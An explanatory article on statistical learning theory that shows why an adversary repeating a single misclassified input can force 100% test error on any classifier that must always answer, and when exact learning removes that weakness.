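# Why an adversary who repeats one mistake can force high test error on any classifier that must always answer

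## What does an ordinary learning guarantee promise about test error?

Binary classification sorts inputs into two groups, labelled 0 and 1, by a rule that a computer infers from examples. Statistical learning theory studies how many examples a learning procedure needs before its rule makes few mistakes on new inputs. The classical answers go back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, Soviet mathematicians who worked on the question from the 1960s, and to Leslie Valiant, who introduced the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework in 1984. These answers assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) removed this assumption in *Beyond Perturbations* and observed that an adversary can then force a high error rate by repeating a single input that the classifier gets wrong, even when the true rule belongs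 to a known and simple class. This does not contradict the classical theorems, because they limit the error rate only on inputs drawn from the same source as the training examples.

### Inputs, target, class and error

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, which could be medical scans but in most of what follows are numbers on a line. The target f gives each input its correct label and is the same in training and at test time. A learner receives n inputs, drawn independently from a training distribution P, each with its correct label. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls such examples honest. The learner uses them to produce a classifier h, which must label every input in X.

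The error region of h is the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. The error of h is the probability that P gives to that set:

err_P(h) = P(x : h(x) ≠ f(x)).

If err_P(h) is 0.01, then on average one in a hundred fresh inputs from P will land in the error region. That region can contain a great many inputs even when err_P(h) is very small.

If f could be any function, the labels in the sample would carry no information about the labels of other inputs. So the theory fixes a hypothesis class C, a known set of rules among which the learner looks for the target. Learning is realizable when f belongs to C and the training labels contain no noise. In the harder case, where no rule in C has to be perfect, the learner can only hope to come close to the best rule in C. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that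 the number of examples needed then generally grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the excess error the learner will tolerate. A difficulty that persists in the realizable case therefore cannot come from noise or from a badly chosen class.

The standard way to learn is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks a rule in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. In the realizable case f makes none, so ERM always returns a consistent rule, one that fits every example. There are usually many consistent rules, which together form the version space, and ERM may return any of them. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, note that some ERM procedure comes arbitrarily close to the largest error in the version space. A guarantee for ERM in general must therefore hold even when the procedure picks one of the worst consistent rules.

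### Three small classes and their VC dimension

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible C is. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures this flexibility by the labellings that rules in C can produce on finite sets of inputs. The number of rules in C is a poor measure, because there are infinitely many ways to cut a line at a point, yet such cuts are very easy to learn. C shatters a set of k inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some rule in C produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that C shatters. To prove that it equals d, we find one shattered set of size d and show that C shatters no set of size d + 1.

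Thresholds on the line are a simple example. The threshold at a labels every input x ≥ a as 1 and every input below a as 0. The threshold at −1 gives the input 0 the label 1, and the threshold at 1 gives it the label 0, so the class shatters the set {0}. It can't shatter any set of two inputs, because a threshold that labels the left input 1 must also label the right one 1. So d = 1. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) proves this the same way.

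An interval classifier labels every input between its two endpoints 1 and every other input 0. An interval can contain both of the inputs 1 and 2, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters the pair. With three inputs, any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible and d = 2.

Each singleton gives 1 to exactly one input and 0 to all others, over an infinite set of inputs such as the whole numbers. Any one input gets 1 from its own singleton and 0 from any other, but no singleton gives 1 to two inputs. So d = 1 again, although the error rates below show that this class behaves rather differently from thresholds.

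| Class | Inputs labelled 1 | VC dimension | Labellings possible on m inputs | For m = 10 (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | all from a upwards | 1 | m + 1 | 11 |
| Intervals | all between two endpoints | 2 | m(m + 1)/2 + 1 | 56 |
| Singletons | exactly one | 1 | m + 1 | 11 |

The last two columns show why the dimension matters. When m is at most d, a class of dimension d can label some set of m points in all 2^m ways. When m is larger than d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings to at most (em/d)^d, where e is 2.718…, so the number grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d.

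By contrast, no number of examples is enough to learn a class of infinite VC dimension under every P. Suppose that C shatters a set of 2n inputs and that P is uniform on them. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the set unseen, and every labelling of the unseen inputs still fits the data. If a coin flip chose each label of the target, any learner would on average mislabel half of the unseen inputs, so its average error would be at least a quarter. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters a set of 2n inputs for every n, so the argument holds for any number of examples.

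The VC dimension often matches the number of adjustable parameters. Sutherland shows that linear rules in k-dimensional space have VC dimension k + 1. But a family of sine waves, rounded to 0 or 1, has infinite VC dimension even though frequency is its only parameter.

### The guarantee, and a proof for thresholds

Under a PAC guarantee, for every distribution P and every target f in C, the learned classifier h satisfies err_P(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, such as one in which all n draws are the same input, and the ε allows for fine detail that a finite sample does not determine. For a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues quote the standard value of ε as Õ(d/n), where Õ omits logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ.

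The proof is short for thresholds. Let f be the rule with its threshold at t, and let h be any consistent threshold rule, with its threshold at a. Suppose a lies to the right of t. Then the two rules disagree exactly on the inputs from t up to a, where f gives 1 and h gives 0. No training example lies there, because h classifies every training example correctly.

Let R be the interval that starts at t, extends to the right and has probability exactly ε under P. (If the probability on that side is less than ε, an error above ε cannot occur there. The proof also assumes that P is spread smoothly along the line; allowing single points to have positive probability takes only a little more care.) If err_P(h) is above ε, the region of disagreement covers R, so R contains no training example either. One draw from P misses R with probability 1 − ε, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n,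 which is at most exp(−εn).

When a lies to the left of t the argument is the mirror image, with a stretch L on the other side. A consistent rule can thus have error above ε only if the sample missed R or missed L, and so

Pr[some consistent threshold has error above ε] ≤ 2 exp(−εn).

R and L depend on t and P but not on h, so the bound covers every consistent threshold at once. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = ln(2/δ)/n. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ln(200) is about 5.3, so the error is below about 0.53% with 99% confidence. Ten times the data lowers this bound to 0.053%. Reducing δ takes less extra data than reducing ε by the same factor. At 1,000 examples, moving from 99% to 99.99% confidence raises the bound only to 0.99%.

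No method could do much better than this. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, cites a lower bound of ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples for any learner and all but some trivial classes. For 0.53% error at 99% confidence, the bound is about 860 examples.

### From thresholds to any class of finite dimension

In a general class there are no two stretches to watch, and the proof counts labellings instead. A fixed rule with error above ε fits all n examples with probability at most exp(−εn), as before. If C is finite, one can add these chances up over all its rules and get at most |C| exp(−εn). For an infinite class that sum is useless. The standard remedy is to bring in, for the purposes of the proof only, a second sample of n inputs from P. A rule with error above ε will typically make at least εn/2 mistakes on the second sample. If it made none on the first, then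 all its mistakes fell in one half of the 2n inputs, and a random split into halves produces that with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). On 2n inputs the class has at most (2en/d)^d labellings, so the sum is finite again. Hanneke states the resulting bound with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule satisfies

err_P(h) ≤ (2/n) · [d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)].

For 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, this bound gives 4.0% when d = 1 and 6.1% for intervals. The 4.0% is more than seven times the 0.53% just derived for thresholds, which also have d = 1. Part of the gap arises because the proof has to cover every class, which makes the bound loose, but part of it is real, as singletons show.

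Let P be uniform on 200 inputs, and let the target put its single 1 on an input outside the 200, so that every training label is 0. After 1,000 draws, about 1.3 of the 200 inputs remain unseen on average, and at least one remains unseen in roughly three samples out of four. A consistent singleton may put its 1 on an unseen input, and its error is then 1/200, or 0.5%. For thresholds, some consistent rule has an error that large in at most about 1.3% of samples. More generally, Hanneke and Xu show that the worst ERM procedure for singletons has error of order log(n)/n, while for thresholds on the whole numbers it is of order 1/n.

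So the general bound must keep its logarithm if it is to hold for every ERM procedure. Hanneke avoided this logarithm with a different learner, which trains many consistent rules on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. This reduces the error to order (d + log(1/δ))/n, and no learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues list simpler procedures later studied for the same purpose, including a vote of three ERM classifiers. The refinement changes little here because all these results bound the same quantity, the probability of the error region under P.

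### A small error region need not be an empty one

If P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and h is a threshold classifier learned from 1,000 examples, the sample shows only that the true cut lies between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Unless h's threshold matches the true cut exactly, the error region is an interval, perhaps a few thousandths long, containing infinitely many inputs, each with probability zero under P. With more data the interval gets shorter, but it still contains infinitely many inputs.

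Singletons give a sharper example. Suppose the target outputs 1 only on input t, h outputs 1 only on a different input u, and P gives both inputs probability zero. Then h fits every training example and err_P(h) = 0, but h is wrong on both t and u.

For test inputs from P this hardly matters, because they almost never land on such points. The guarantee assumes that test inputs do come from P. Ben-David and colleagues describe the learner's goal in this framework as a small error on future examples from the same distribution as the training data. Write Q for the test distribution and err_Q(h) for the probability that Q gives to the error region. The bound on err_P(h) is a bound on the test error if Q = P, but the theorem does not relate err_Q(h) to err_P(h) for any other Q, and err_Q(h) can be as high as 1 if Q lies wholly inside the error region. The guarantee holds "for every distribution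 P" only in the sense that P can be any distribution, as long as the same P supplies both the training examples and the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues report that before their work no guarantee was known for an arbitrary pair P and Q, even for intervals on the line.

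## How can one mistake become a 100% test error?

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs partly because of spammers. Websites use classifiers to block explicit images, and spammers keep producing variants of their images to get past them. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) documented this in *Stealthy Porn*. They collected about four million images from two Chinese social media platforms and found over 4,000 explicit advertisements that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed. Of these, 35.6% got past all four. This is not the miss rate for explicit images in general, because the study kept only images that had evaded at least one detector. One campaign used 1,325 of them.

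The spammers visibly distorted their pictures by blurring them, adding noise or turning them grey. Most research on adversarial inputs had assumed changes too small for a person to notice, and guarantees based on that assumption do not cover a picture with a large coloured rectangle across it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore put no limit on how far the test inputs may differ from the training inputs. They gave two reasons why no learner that must always answer can handle such unrestricted inputs.

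### Distant inputs and concentrated inputs

Some test inputs may lie so far from the training data that the data carry no information about their labels. Suppose P gives probability zero to a region A, and C contains two rules that agree everywhere outside A and disagree everywhere inside it. The training sample looks the same whichever rule is the target, so the learner produces the same classifier. If Q lies entirely inside A, the classifier's error rates under the two targets add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least a half. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses the same comparison for inputs that the training distribution never produces, and notes that the argument also covers randomized procedures.

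The other reason is that an adversary can concentrate the test inputs on or near an error. This works even in a neighbourhood with plenty of training data, where the classifier labels almost everything correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example using rules that split the plane along a straight line. A dense cluster of test inputs sits close to training inputs labelled 0, but every input in the cluster might have the label 1. An adversary who has found one such input can repeat it.

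Security researchers had already described most of this attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, discussed a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits unaltered test inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, spelled out the next step, sending copies of that input from then on. Both papers concerned trained classifiers with a measurable error rate on ordinary data, so a reader could still have blamed the errors on noisy labels or a poorly chosen model. Goldwasser and colleagues ruled out both explanations by making the argument for the realizable case.

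### The proof

Let h be a classifier that labels every input and always gives the same input the same label. Let E be its error region. Then

max over all Q of err_Q(h) = 1 if E contains at least one input, and 0 if E is empty.

If E is empty, every Q gives it probability zero, so err_Q(h) = 0 for every Q. If E contains an input x*, let Q be the distribution that gives x* probability 1. Every test input is then x*, and h is wrong on x*, so err_Q(h) = 1.

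The training distribution, the number of examples and the VC dimension do not appear in it. They affect how large E is under P, and the maximum depends only on whether E has anything in it. (For a classifier that flips coins, the maximum can also lie strictly between 0 and 1.)

Suppose we require only that err_Q(h) be at most 99% for every Q. Since the maximum over Q is either 0 or 1, a classifier that meets this requirement must have an empty error region, so it makes no mistakes at all. Any tolerance ε below 1 is therefore as strict as a tolerance of zero. Allowing for unlucky training samples relaxes this only slightly. If, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, err_Q(h) ≤ ε for every Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner has identified the target exactly.

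*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) states that, for losses in general, the largest average loss over all test distributions equals the largest loss on any single input. A learner therefore does well on every possible distribution if and only if it is an exact learner. The paper adds that doing well in the ordinary statistical sense does not guarantee exact learning.

So a guarantee for arbitrary test distributions requires a concession. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) names two options, making structural assumptions or letting the classifier abstain on some inputs. The organizers of a contest described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) took the second. They asked for a model that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a confident mistake, which they defined as naming one class when a unanimous panel of people names the other. The model could abstain on any number of adversarial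 inputs, provided it reached 80% accuracy on a private set of clean images.

### A worked attack on a threshold classifier

Let P be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the target have a threshold at 0.5, so that it labels inputs 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below. Suppose the largest training input labelled 0 is 0.4991 and the smallest labelled 1 is 0.5012. This is a typical sample for 1,000 training examples, where the gap around the true threshold is about 0.002 on average. The learner puts its threshold halfway between these two inputs, at 0.50015.

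The classifier h and the target now disagree on the inputs from 0.5 up to, but not including, 0.50015. This interval is 0.00015 long, so err_P(h) is 0.015%, or one mistake in about 6,667 inputs, which is very low by ordinary standards.

The adversary submits 0.5001. The correct label is 1 because 0.5001 is above 0.5, but h outputs 0 because 0.5001 is below 0.50015. The adversary submits the same number 999 more times and h outputs 0 each time, so the error on these 1,000 test inputs is 100%.

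Instead of repeating one number, the adversary could draw 1,000 different numbers between 0.5 and 0.50015, and h would get all of them wrong too. Filtering out duplicates therefore wouldn't prevent this attack.

More training data would not protect the classifier. With a million examples, the average gap shrinks to about 0.000002, so the classifier would almost certainly label 0.5001 correctly. But the adversary could pick a number closer to 0.5, and the error would again be 100%.

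Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 7,000 examples of each. For each letter, they took the first reserved image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 variants of it, each by changing a single pixel by at most 4 levels out of 256. These variants formed half of the test set, and ordinary letters formed the other half. One of their classifiers, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), had an error rate of 3.6% on ordinary letters. If it gets all the variants wrong, as it did the eight originals, its error on the mixed test set is about 52%.

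### Who moves when

The attack depends on the adversary choosing after the learner has finished. The game runs as follows.

1. The adversary picks a target f in C and a training distribution P, knowing which learning procedure it faces.
2. Chance draws n training inputs from P, and the learner receives them with their correct labels.
3. The learner commits to a classifier h.
4. The adversary looks at h and chooses the test inputs.
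5. The classifier labels them all, without changing in the meantime.

In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, after step 4 the learner may look at the unlabelled test inputs and decide which to reject. Without this extra move, the adversary moves last.

Gilmer and colleagues observe that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker must go first. An attack procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. The order of moves also changes what the learner must guarantee. If the guarantee is "with high probability over the training sample, err_Q(h) is small for every Q", then Q can depend on h, and the guarantee amounts to exact identification. A weaker guarantee, "for every Q, with high probability over the training sample, err_Q(h) is small", suits an adversary with less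 knowledge, who must fix Q before the sample exists.

It is also easy to overstate what the adversary can do in step 1. Two claims hold, and they need separate arguments.

The proof above shows that for every target f and every classifier h that differs from f somewhere, some Q produces an error of 1. It does not show that h differs from f. For example, a learner might ignore its data and always return the threshold at 0.5. If the true threshold is 0.5, the returned classifier matches the target exactly, and no adversary can make it err. So not every classifier can be driven to 100% error.

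The second claim is that every learner fails on some target. The stubborn learner just described fails on every target except one. For thresholds, the claim holds for any learner. Suppose the true threshold t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the learner gets n examples labelled by it. The examples show which gap contains t, but every position within that gap remains equally likely. The classifier the learner returns can match the target on every input for at most one value of t. Any single value has probability zero, so the chance of an exact match is zero. A learner that fails with probability 1 when t is random must also fail with probability 1 for some particular t, and indeed for almost all of them. The adversary can fix such a t at step 1, before the sample exists, and will find a mistake at step 4 with probability 1.

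This second argument works only if more than one rule in the class fits the data, which is not true for every class. If a finite sample can identify the target rule, the error region can be empty, and then the adversary has no mistake to repeat.

### Why a large test set gives no protection

If a classifier is wrong once in 6,667 inputs, 1,000 independent draws from P will rarely contain more than one or two mistakes, because each draw is a new chance to be right. But if the test set is 1,000 copies of one input, the classifier gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. The table shows the difference for the threshold classifier above.

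| Test set of 1,000 inputs | Expected error | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from P | 0.015% | No mistakes in 86% of test sets, more than two in about 1 in 2,000 |
| One draw from P, copied 1,000 times | 0.015% | 0% error, except for 100% in about 1 test set in 6,667 |
| Copies of 0.5001 | 100% | 100% error every time |

In the middle row, each test input taken alone still has the distribution P, and the expected error is unchanged. But the inputs are copies of one another, not independent draws, so the test error is either 0% or 100%. An adversary who can check an input before committing to it discards the 6,666 harmless draws and keeps the harmful one, which gives the bottom row.

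Goodfellow calculated the error under attack for a classifier with a 2% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images, when the adversary can submit 10,000 inputs. The adversary needs 50 ordinary images on average to find a mistake, then submits that image 9,950 more times, for a total error of 99.51%. In general, with m inputs and an ordinary error rate r, the error under attack is about (m − 1/r)/m, which approaches 1 as m grows for any r above zero. To hold this error to 5% over 10,000 inputs, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thought it reasonable to believe that for many tasks even the best possible classifier has a higher error rate than that.

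The formula applies to an adversary who searches for a mistake by drawing inputs from P, and this search fails if r is zero. The proof also covers adversaries who find a mistake in another way. In the singleton example of the previous section, h had zero error under P but was still wrong on two inputs. Drawing from P would never find them, but an adversary who knows both h and f could identify them directly.

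Goodfellow makes the same complaint about the usual way of measuring robustness to small perturbations. Researchers take test images at random, let an adversary alter each one slightly, and report the average error. The adversary controls the alteration but not the starting image, so the result is still an average over independent draws. A deterministic model that scores well on this measure can still have one image that it always gets wrong.

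Goodfellow describes repetition as a failure of independence, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a change of distribution, and both descriptions fit. Once the adversary has settled on 0.5001, its thousand copies are independent draws from a Q that gives 0.5001 probability 1. If we include the search for that input, the later inputs depend on how h answered the earlier ones. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) treats independent draws from an adversarial Q and test inputs chosen by an adversary without independence as separate settings. Repetition produces 100% error in both settings for a fixed classifier that must always answer.

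### Clusters that arise without an adversary

The proof does not require Q to come from someone with bad intentions. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans made before 2019 to detect abnormal ones. None of those scans showed COVID-19, so the classifier may miss the abnormalities it causes. When the disease spreads, many similar scans arrive at once, and if the classifier is wrong about one, it is likely to be wrong about most.

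Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the older kinds of scan and misses every scan with the new disease. If the new disease accounts for 30% of incoming scans, the test error is 30.7%. The error stays below 100% because only some of the scans fall in the error region, whereas an adversary can choose every test input from it. Goldwasser and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and did not experiment on lung scans, so it does not show how badly a real classifier would have done.

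The example also depends on the correct labels staying the same. A radiologist in 2018 would have called a scan showing COVID-19 damage abnormal too, so only the mix of inputs has changed. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with a change in the law on illegal images, which would alter the correct labels. Their argument does not address that problem.

They note that each new scan may look normal by itself and that the scans are suspicious only as a group. A classifier that labels one scan at a time cannot detect this, and their algorithm relies on processing the test inputs together.

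## When is there no mistake left to repeat?

An adversary has no mistake to repeat if the learner has found the target exactly. The previous section showed that for thresholds on the line, every learner fails to do this for some target. For other classes a learner can succeed, sometimes with as few as 30 examples. Success depends on how much the other rules in C differ from the target on inputs from P.

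### The closest competing rule

The separation of f under P is the smallest probability with which another rule in C disagrees with f:

sep(f) = min over all g in C other than f of P(x : g(x) ≠ f(x)).

(An infinite class may have no smallest value. The separation is then the largest number that none of these probabilities falls below, and it can be 0 even if every one of them is positive.)

Suppose the separation is 0.1, so every rule in C other than f has an error rate of at least 0.1. Suppose also that the learner has enough examples for the ordinary guarantee to put the error of every consistent rule below 0.1, with 99% confidence. Then, with the same confidence, f is the only consistent rule, and ERM returns it. In general, a bound on the average error guarantees no errors once it falls below the separation. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*,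 used this argument to turn ordinary learners into exact ones. The argument requires the learner to return a rule from C. The majority vote in Hanneke's optimal learner can lie outside C, so it may have a nonzero error rate below 0.1, which no rule in C can have.

Suppose the separation is 0, and fix any number of examples n. C then contains a rule g, different from f, whose probability p of disagreeing with f is so small that np is below 1%. With probability at least 1 − np, which is more than 99%, all n examples miss the region where f and g disagree. The examples then have the same labels under both rules, so the learner returns the same classifier for both and is wrong about at least one. Its failure probabilities on f and g therefore add to more than 99%, so at least one exceeds 49%. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any larger n the class contains a rule even closer to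 f.

The adversary has to choose the target based on n. Suppose P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, the true threshold is a fraction, and the learner goes through a fixed list of fractions and returns the first one that fits the data. The separation is still 0, but only finitely many fractions come before the true one on the list. Each of them disagrees with it on an interval of positive length, so enough data will almost certainly rule them all out. How much data is enough depends on the target, and no single sample size is enough for every target.

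*Beyond Statistical Learning*, a position paper by András György, Tor Lattimore, Nevena Lazić and Csaba Szepesvári of Google DeepMind, uses the same comparison of two rules to bound the number of examples needed to identify the target exactly. Let s be the smallest separation of any rule in C. With fewer than 1/(2s) examples, every learner fails to identify some target with probability at least 1/4. If C is finite, ln(|C|/δ)/s examples are enough for confidence 1 − δ, because each wrong rule fits n random examples with probability at most exp(−sn). The two figures differ only by a logarithmic factor, so the amount of data needed depends mainly on the separation.

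### Four classes compared

For thresholds under uniform P, the separation is 0, because two thresholds a distance η apart disagree with probability η, and η can be as small as we like. Storing numbers with finite precision, as a computer does, makes the separation positive, but it can still be far too small to help. If inputs and thresholds have nine decimal places, the learner must see the two inputs on either side of the cut, and it needs about 7.6 billion examples to be 99.9% sure of seeing both.

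A singleton on strings of k bits labels one string 1 and all the others 0. For k = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings. Any two singletons disagree on exactly two of them, so the separation under uniform P is about 1 in 524,000. Ordinary learning is trivial, because every singleton has an error rate below 0.0002% before the learner has seen any data. Exact identification is much harder, because each example labelled 0 eliminates only one candidate, so in practice the learner has to see the one string labelled 1. With 10,000 examples the chance of this is below 1%, and it takes about 7.2 million to raise it to 99.9%.

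Changing the training distribution P would not help the learner. Pérez-Guijarro (2024), in *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations*, proved that no polynomial number of examples is enough to learn singletons, whatever P is and however long the learner computes. The probabilities of the strings add up to 1, so P cannot make all of them likely. For k-bit strings, the chance that n examples miss the string labelled 1, averaged over all targets, is at least (1 − 2^(−k))^n, which is about 99% for 20 bits and 10,000 examples.

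The proof also applies if the classifier only has to be right on each string separately with probability at least 2/3 over the draw of the sample. A learner that met this weaker requirement could train on many independent samples and take a majority vote on each string. The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of samples, so a number proportional to k would make the vote right on all 2^k strings, and the learner would have identified the target.

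All this assumes that P is the same for every target. If P could depend on the target, it might give half its probability to the string labelled 1, and ten examples would reveal that string with 99.9% probability. Pérez-Guijarro uses a similar trick in another proof, where the frequencies of the training inputs encode information for the learner.

A parity picks some of the k bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The class of parities has VC dimension k. Parities can produce every labelling of the k strings that contain a single 1, because a parity labels such a string 1 exactly when it picks the bit that is 1. They cannot produce every labelling of a larger set, because k + 1 strings have 2^(k+1) labellings and there are only 2^k parities.

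Under uniform P, parities have a separation of 1/2, although their VC dimension makes them look much harder than singletons. For any two different parities, there is a bit that only one of them uses. Whatever the other bits are, flipping this bit changes the output of only that parity, so the two agree for one value of the bit and disagree for the other. A wrong parity is therefore wrong on half of all inputs.

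Each random example eliminates a given wrong parity with probability 1/2, so it survives k + m examples with probability 2^(−k−m). There are fewer than 2^k wrong parities, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 2^(−m). With 20 bits and 30 examples, the chance that the sample fails to determine the target is at most about 1 in 1,000. The general bound quoted in the first section would require about 640 examples for the same confidence. The learner can find the one remaining parity by Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, because each example is a linear equation in which it matters only whether the sum is odd or even. The error region is then empty, so even an adversary who knows everything about the classifier has no mistake to repeat.

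On a small finite domain, the learner needs no prior knowledge of the target. Suppose each input consists of the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. If C contains every possible rule, its VC dimension is also 1,024. Under uniform P, a sample of about 14,200 examples has a 99.9% chance of including every input, and the learner can then copy the labels into a table. With twenty questions, it would need about 22 million examples.

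| Class, under uniform P | VC dimension | Separation | Examples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| Singletons on 20-bit strings | 1 | about 1 in 524,000 | about 7.2 million |
| Parities of 20 bits | 20 | 1/2 | 30 |
| All rules on 10-bit strings | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | about 14,200 |

The two classes with the lowest VC dimension need the most data. The VC dimension limits how slowly the error bound can fall as examples accumulate, but the separation determines how small the bound must get.

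### One class can be both easy and hard

The separation can vary widely between targets in the same class. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 when certain bits are all 1. A simple learner starts by requiring every bit, then drops any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. If the target requires l bits, an example that lets the learner drop a given superfluous bit has probability 2^(−l−1) under uniform P. Gourdeau derives a sample size from this probability. For 20 bits and 99.9% confidence, it is 159 examples when the target requires three bits and about 650,000 when it requires fifteen.

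It also depends on P. Suppose the first bit is 0 in every training input. Two parities that differ only in whether they use the first bit then agree on all training inputs, so the separation drops from 1/2 to 0. They disagree on every input whose first bit is 1, and an adversary can submit any of those as test inputs. Gourdeau excludes such cases by requiring that flipping one bit of an input change its probability by at most a factor α. The separation of parities is then at least 1/(1 + α). For α = 3 this is 1/4, and 73 examples suffice instead of the 30 above.

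### What bounded VC dimension and realizability contribute

Bounded VC dimension and realizability both help the learner, so an impossibility result that holds under them is stronger than one that requires dropping them. Thresholds and parities both satisfy these assumptions, but thresholds still have separation 0, while parities escape the impossibility under uniform P. The assumptions therefore neither cause the problem nor prevent it. They do keep error low on ordinary inputs, which is why a test error of 100% is surprising.

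When C has unbounded VC dimension, ERM's error can be 100% even without an adversary. In an example from Hanneke and Xu, C contains every rule that gives 1 to only finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, plus the target, which gives 1 to all of them. The rule that gives 1 to the training inputs and 0 to everything else fits the data perfectly, so ERM may return it. Under uniform P its error rate is 100%, however many examples there are, so an adversary wouldn't need to look for a mistake.

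Hanneke and Xu also classify how fast the error of the worst ERM procedure falls when P stays fixed and the sample grows. It falls exponentially for every P only if the class is finite. For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, the guaranteed rate is 1/n or log(n)/n. For classes of infinite VC dimension, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly or not at all. Finite classes achieve the exponential rate because there is a smallest positive error rate among their rules, so the data soon eliminate every rule with positive error. The remaining rules have error 0 under P but may still differ from f on inputs that P never produces, so the data may not identify f exactly.

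If realizability fails because the target lies outside C, every rule in C differs from the target somewhere, so ERM's error region will never be empty, however much data it gets. Noisy labels can also make the data inconsistent with the target. If one of the 30 parity examples has the wrong label, then almost certainly no parity fits all of them, and Gaussian elimination finds no solution. Noise also limits classifiers that may abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the best rule has error rate η, no such classifier can guarantee that errors plus rejections stay below the order of √η.

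The argument also assumes, separately from any condition on VC dimension or noise, that f stays the same between training and testing. A learner may identify a parity exactly from 30 examples, but if a different parity is correct at test time, the classifier is wrong on half of all inputs. Examples labelled by the old parity could not have revealed the change. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for detecting illegal images in the United States, because under the law there, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image itself.

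### Linear classifiers and the case for exact learning

A linear classifier outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a cut-off. Linear classifiers are among the simplest in common use, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* uses them to show how much exact learning can differ from ordinary learning. Since doing well on every test distribution requires exact learning, the same results limit how well a learner can generalize to arbitrary new distributions.

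A 40-bit string can be read as two 20-bit numbers, left and right. One rule outputs 1 if left ≥ right, and another outputs 1 if left > right. Both are linear, with powers of two as weights. Under uniform P, each rule outputs 1 about half the time, so both labels are common in training, and every string can occur there. But the rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens for about one string in a million.

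With fewer than 524,288 examples, every learner therefore fails to identify one of these two rules with probability at least 1/4. At that sample size, the general bound from the first section guarantees an error of about 0.25% or less with 99% confidence. If the learner chooses the wrong rule, the adversary only has to keep submitting pairs of equal numbers.

Some linear rules are even closer together. One outputs 1 only on the string of forty 0s, and another always outputs 0. They differ on one string out of about 1.1 trillion, so a learner has to see a substantial share of all strings to tell them apart reliably.

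These bounds apply to whichever of the two targets is harder for the learner. A learner that always returned "left ≥ right" would be perfect whenever that rule was the target. György and his co-authors therefore prove a further result for learners without such a built-in preference. Multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, treat all input bits alike when trained by standard gradient methods. They also treat the labels 0 and 1 alike if the random starting weights of the last layer are symmetric around zero. Swapping the two halves of every string turns "left ≥ right" into "right ≥ left", and then swapping the labels turns that into "left > right". The two rules are therefore equally hard for a network with both symmetries, so it needs on the order of 2^20 examples even if "left ≥ right" is the only target of interest.

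Much of this need for examples comes from drawing them at random. The paper proves that for any linear target on a finite set of d-bit strings, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for a maximum-margin classifier to match the target everywhere. Such a classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. For 40 bits, that is at most 82 examples instead of half a million. But someone who already knows the target has to choose them, and in the paper's simulations, gradient descent took a long time to reach the exact rule even from a well-chosen set.

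Restricting the weights also helps. A majority function outputs whichever value is more common among a fixed, odd-sized subset of the bits, so it is a linear rule in which every weight is 0 or 1. Gourdeau shows that a learner can identify such functions efficiently from random examples when P is uniform. With 20 bits, a bit in the subset agrees with the output on at least about 59% of inputs, while any other bit agrees on exactly 50%. The learner can tell them apart by counting how often each bit agrees with the output, and about 2,500 examples are enough for 99.9% confidence.

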